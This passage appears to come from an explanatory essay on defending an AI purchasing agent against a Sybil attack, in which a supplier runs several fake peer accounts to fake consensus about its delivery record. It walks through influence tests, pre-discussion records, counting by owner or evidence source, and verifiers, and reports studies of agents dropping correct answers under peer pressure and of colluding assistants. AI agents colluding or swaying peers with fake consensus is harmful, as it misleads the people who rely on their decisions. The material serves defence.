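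The test fails when several identities make the same claim. If the supplier's six accounts all say that it delivers on time, removing any one of them leaves five, and the honest agents' votes may not change. The aggregator would have to remove all six at once without being told which accounts belong to the supplier. Ten messages can form 1,023 groups, too many to test in most cases. Removing all messages that share an owner or a document would be more practical if the records were reliable.

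A changed vote also doesn't show that the message was false. If a peer points out a real error, honest agents should change their votes, but the test would discount them for doing so. Random variation between runs could change votes too, so the aggregator would need several runs of each case.

This makes the test more useful for finding influential messages than for deciding how to count votes. The software could flag a message that changes many votes and have someone check its claim. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) used a similar method to measure how much each document influenced a model's answer. That experiment involved documents rather than coordinated agents, so the test's usefulness against a Sybil attack is still speculative.

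### Checking the claim itself

The purchasing agent can record what it believes and why before it reads any messages. It could still be persuaded afterward. In the experiments by Abedini and colleagues, every agent answered alone before the discussion, and many still abandoned correct answers. But the record gives software an answer that peers could not have influenced. If all peers record their answers first, an aggregator can count those instead of the answers given after discussion. Hiding votes until everyone had voted improved decisions in the *Deliberative Curation* simulations, though these did not include a Sybil attack. The supplier's six accounts could still each record a false answer.

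The agent can also use the record to decide when to investigate. If its answer changes after it hears from its peers, it can look for a new fact that justifies the change. For example, it can check the claim that "port records show three late arrivals," but not the claim that "most of us agree."

The agent should then examine each piece of evidence separately. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found that models could identify fabricated statistics in 76 to 100 percent of cases when they looked at the methodology alone. But when models combined several sources, they gave similar estimates whether the statistics were fabricated or valid. An agent could therefore check each document in a separate step and pass only the approved ones to the decision step. The finding supports this approach but doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker.

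An agent checking a supplier could go to the source by getting arrival times from a port or placing a small trial order. The agent should choose the source itself, because a peer's link may lead to a page that the supplier wrote. A trial order is harder to fake, but the supplier could deliver it on time and then neglect the large order that follows.

An independent verifier can do this for the agent. In the healthcare study, a verifier that had the correct answers completely stopped four colluding assistants. When the correct answer isn't known, a system may use several verifiers. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) proposes having a separate group of agents score every answer and combining their scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. A few extreme scores can't move this point far, but the method is reliable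 only if most evaluators are honest. If outsiders can register as evaluators, the supplier can attack that group instead.

### Eight peers who agree

Suppose the purchasing agent asks eight peers about a different supplier, and all eight say that it delivers on time. Six of them have the same owner and cite no evidence. The other two have different owners. One cites a port's arrival records, and the other cites an audit of the supplier's invoices. As before, the agent starts with even odds, and each item it counts multiplies those odds by four.

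| Method | What counts | Odds that the supplier delivers on time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 8 answers | 65,536 to 1 | 99.998% |
| Count by owner | 3 owners | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| Count by evidence root | 2 documents | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |

The differences could change the agent's decision. If an on-time delivery earned the company $1,000 and a late one cost it $20,000, the agent should order only at odds better than 20 to 1. It would order after a plain vote or a count by owner, but not after a count by evidence root. One more independent source in the supplier's favour would raise the odds from the count by evidence root to 64 to 1, so the agent should look for one before giving up the order.

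Each count depends on a different fact that an attacker might hide. If the owner of the six accounts made them look separately owned, counting by owner would again give 65,536 to 1. Counting by evidence root would still give 16 to 1 unless the owner also invented documents.

The agent also needs to check where the two documents got their evidence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) treats sources as independent only if their evidence was gathered separately, such as through different interviews, measurements or datasets. A summary of other reports adds no evidence of its own. If both documents had taken their figures from the same company press release, the odds would be only 4 to 1.

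The stricter counts can also be too low. Suppose the six agents with one owner had each investigated the supplier, and their errors had a correlation of 0.3. The formula for the effective number of reports counts them as about 2.4 independent reports. Together with the two documents, they would justify odds of about 450 to 1. The agent should give them this credit only if it can check that each of them investigated.

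### The cost of ignoring peers

An agent that ignores all its peers is safe from fake consensus but loses their corrections. Suppose the purchasing agent and four honest peers are each independently right 80 percent of the time. A majority vote of the five is then right 94 percent of the time. If attackers could make the vote wrong whenever they interfered, the agent would do better alone only if they interfered with more than about 15 percent of questions.

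Ignoring peers can also make an agent less accurate. In tests by Lee and colleagues, consulting peers raised weaker agents' scores on mathematics problems by up to 17 percentage points, even with an attacker present. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents gained nothing because they already answered every problem correctly on their own. Peers can therefore help an agent most on questions it can't answer well alone, but those are also the questions on which it is least able to recognise a false answer.

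An agent can make larger errors by trusting reports too little than by trusting them too much. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, when reports were independent, GPT-6 Luna mostly ignored them and had an average squared error of 0.079, while Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them too much weight and had an average squared error of 0.014.

Attackers choose which questions to interfere with, so average accuracy is only a partial guide. The supplier would probably save its false accounts for large orders. The purchasing agent could therefore accept its peers' advice on small orders, where a mistake costs little and it will soon see from the delivery who was right. Before placing a large order, it could require evidence it can check itself.
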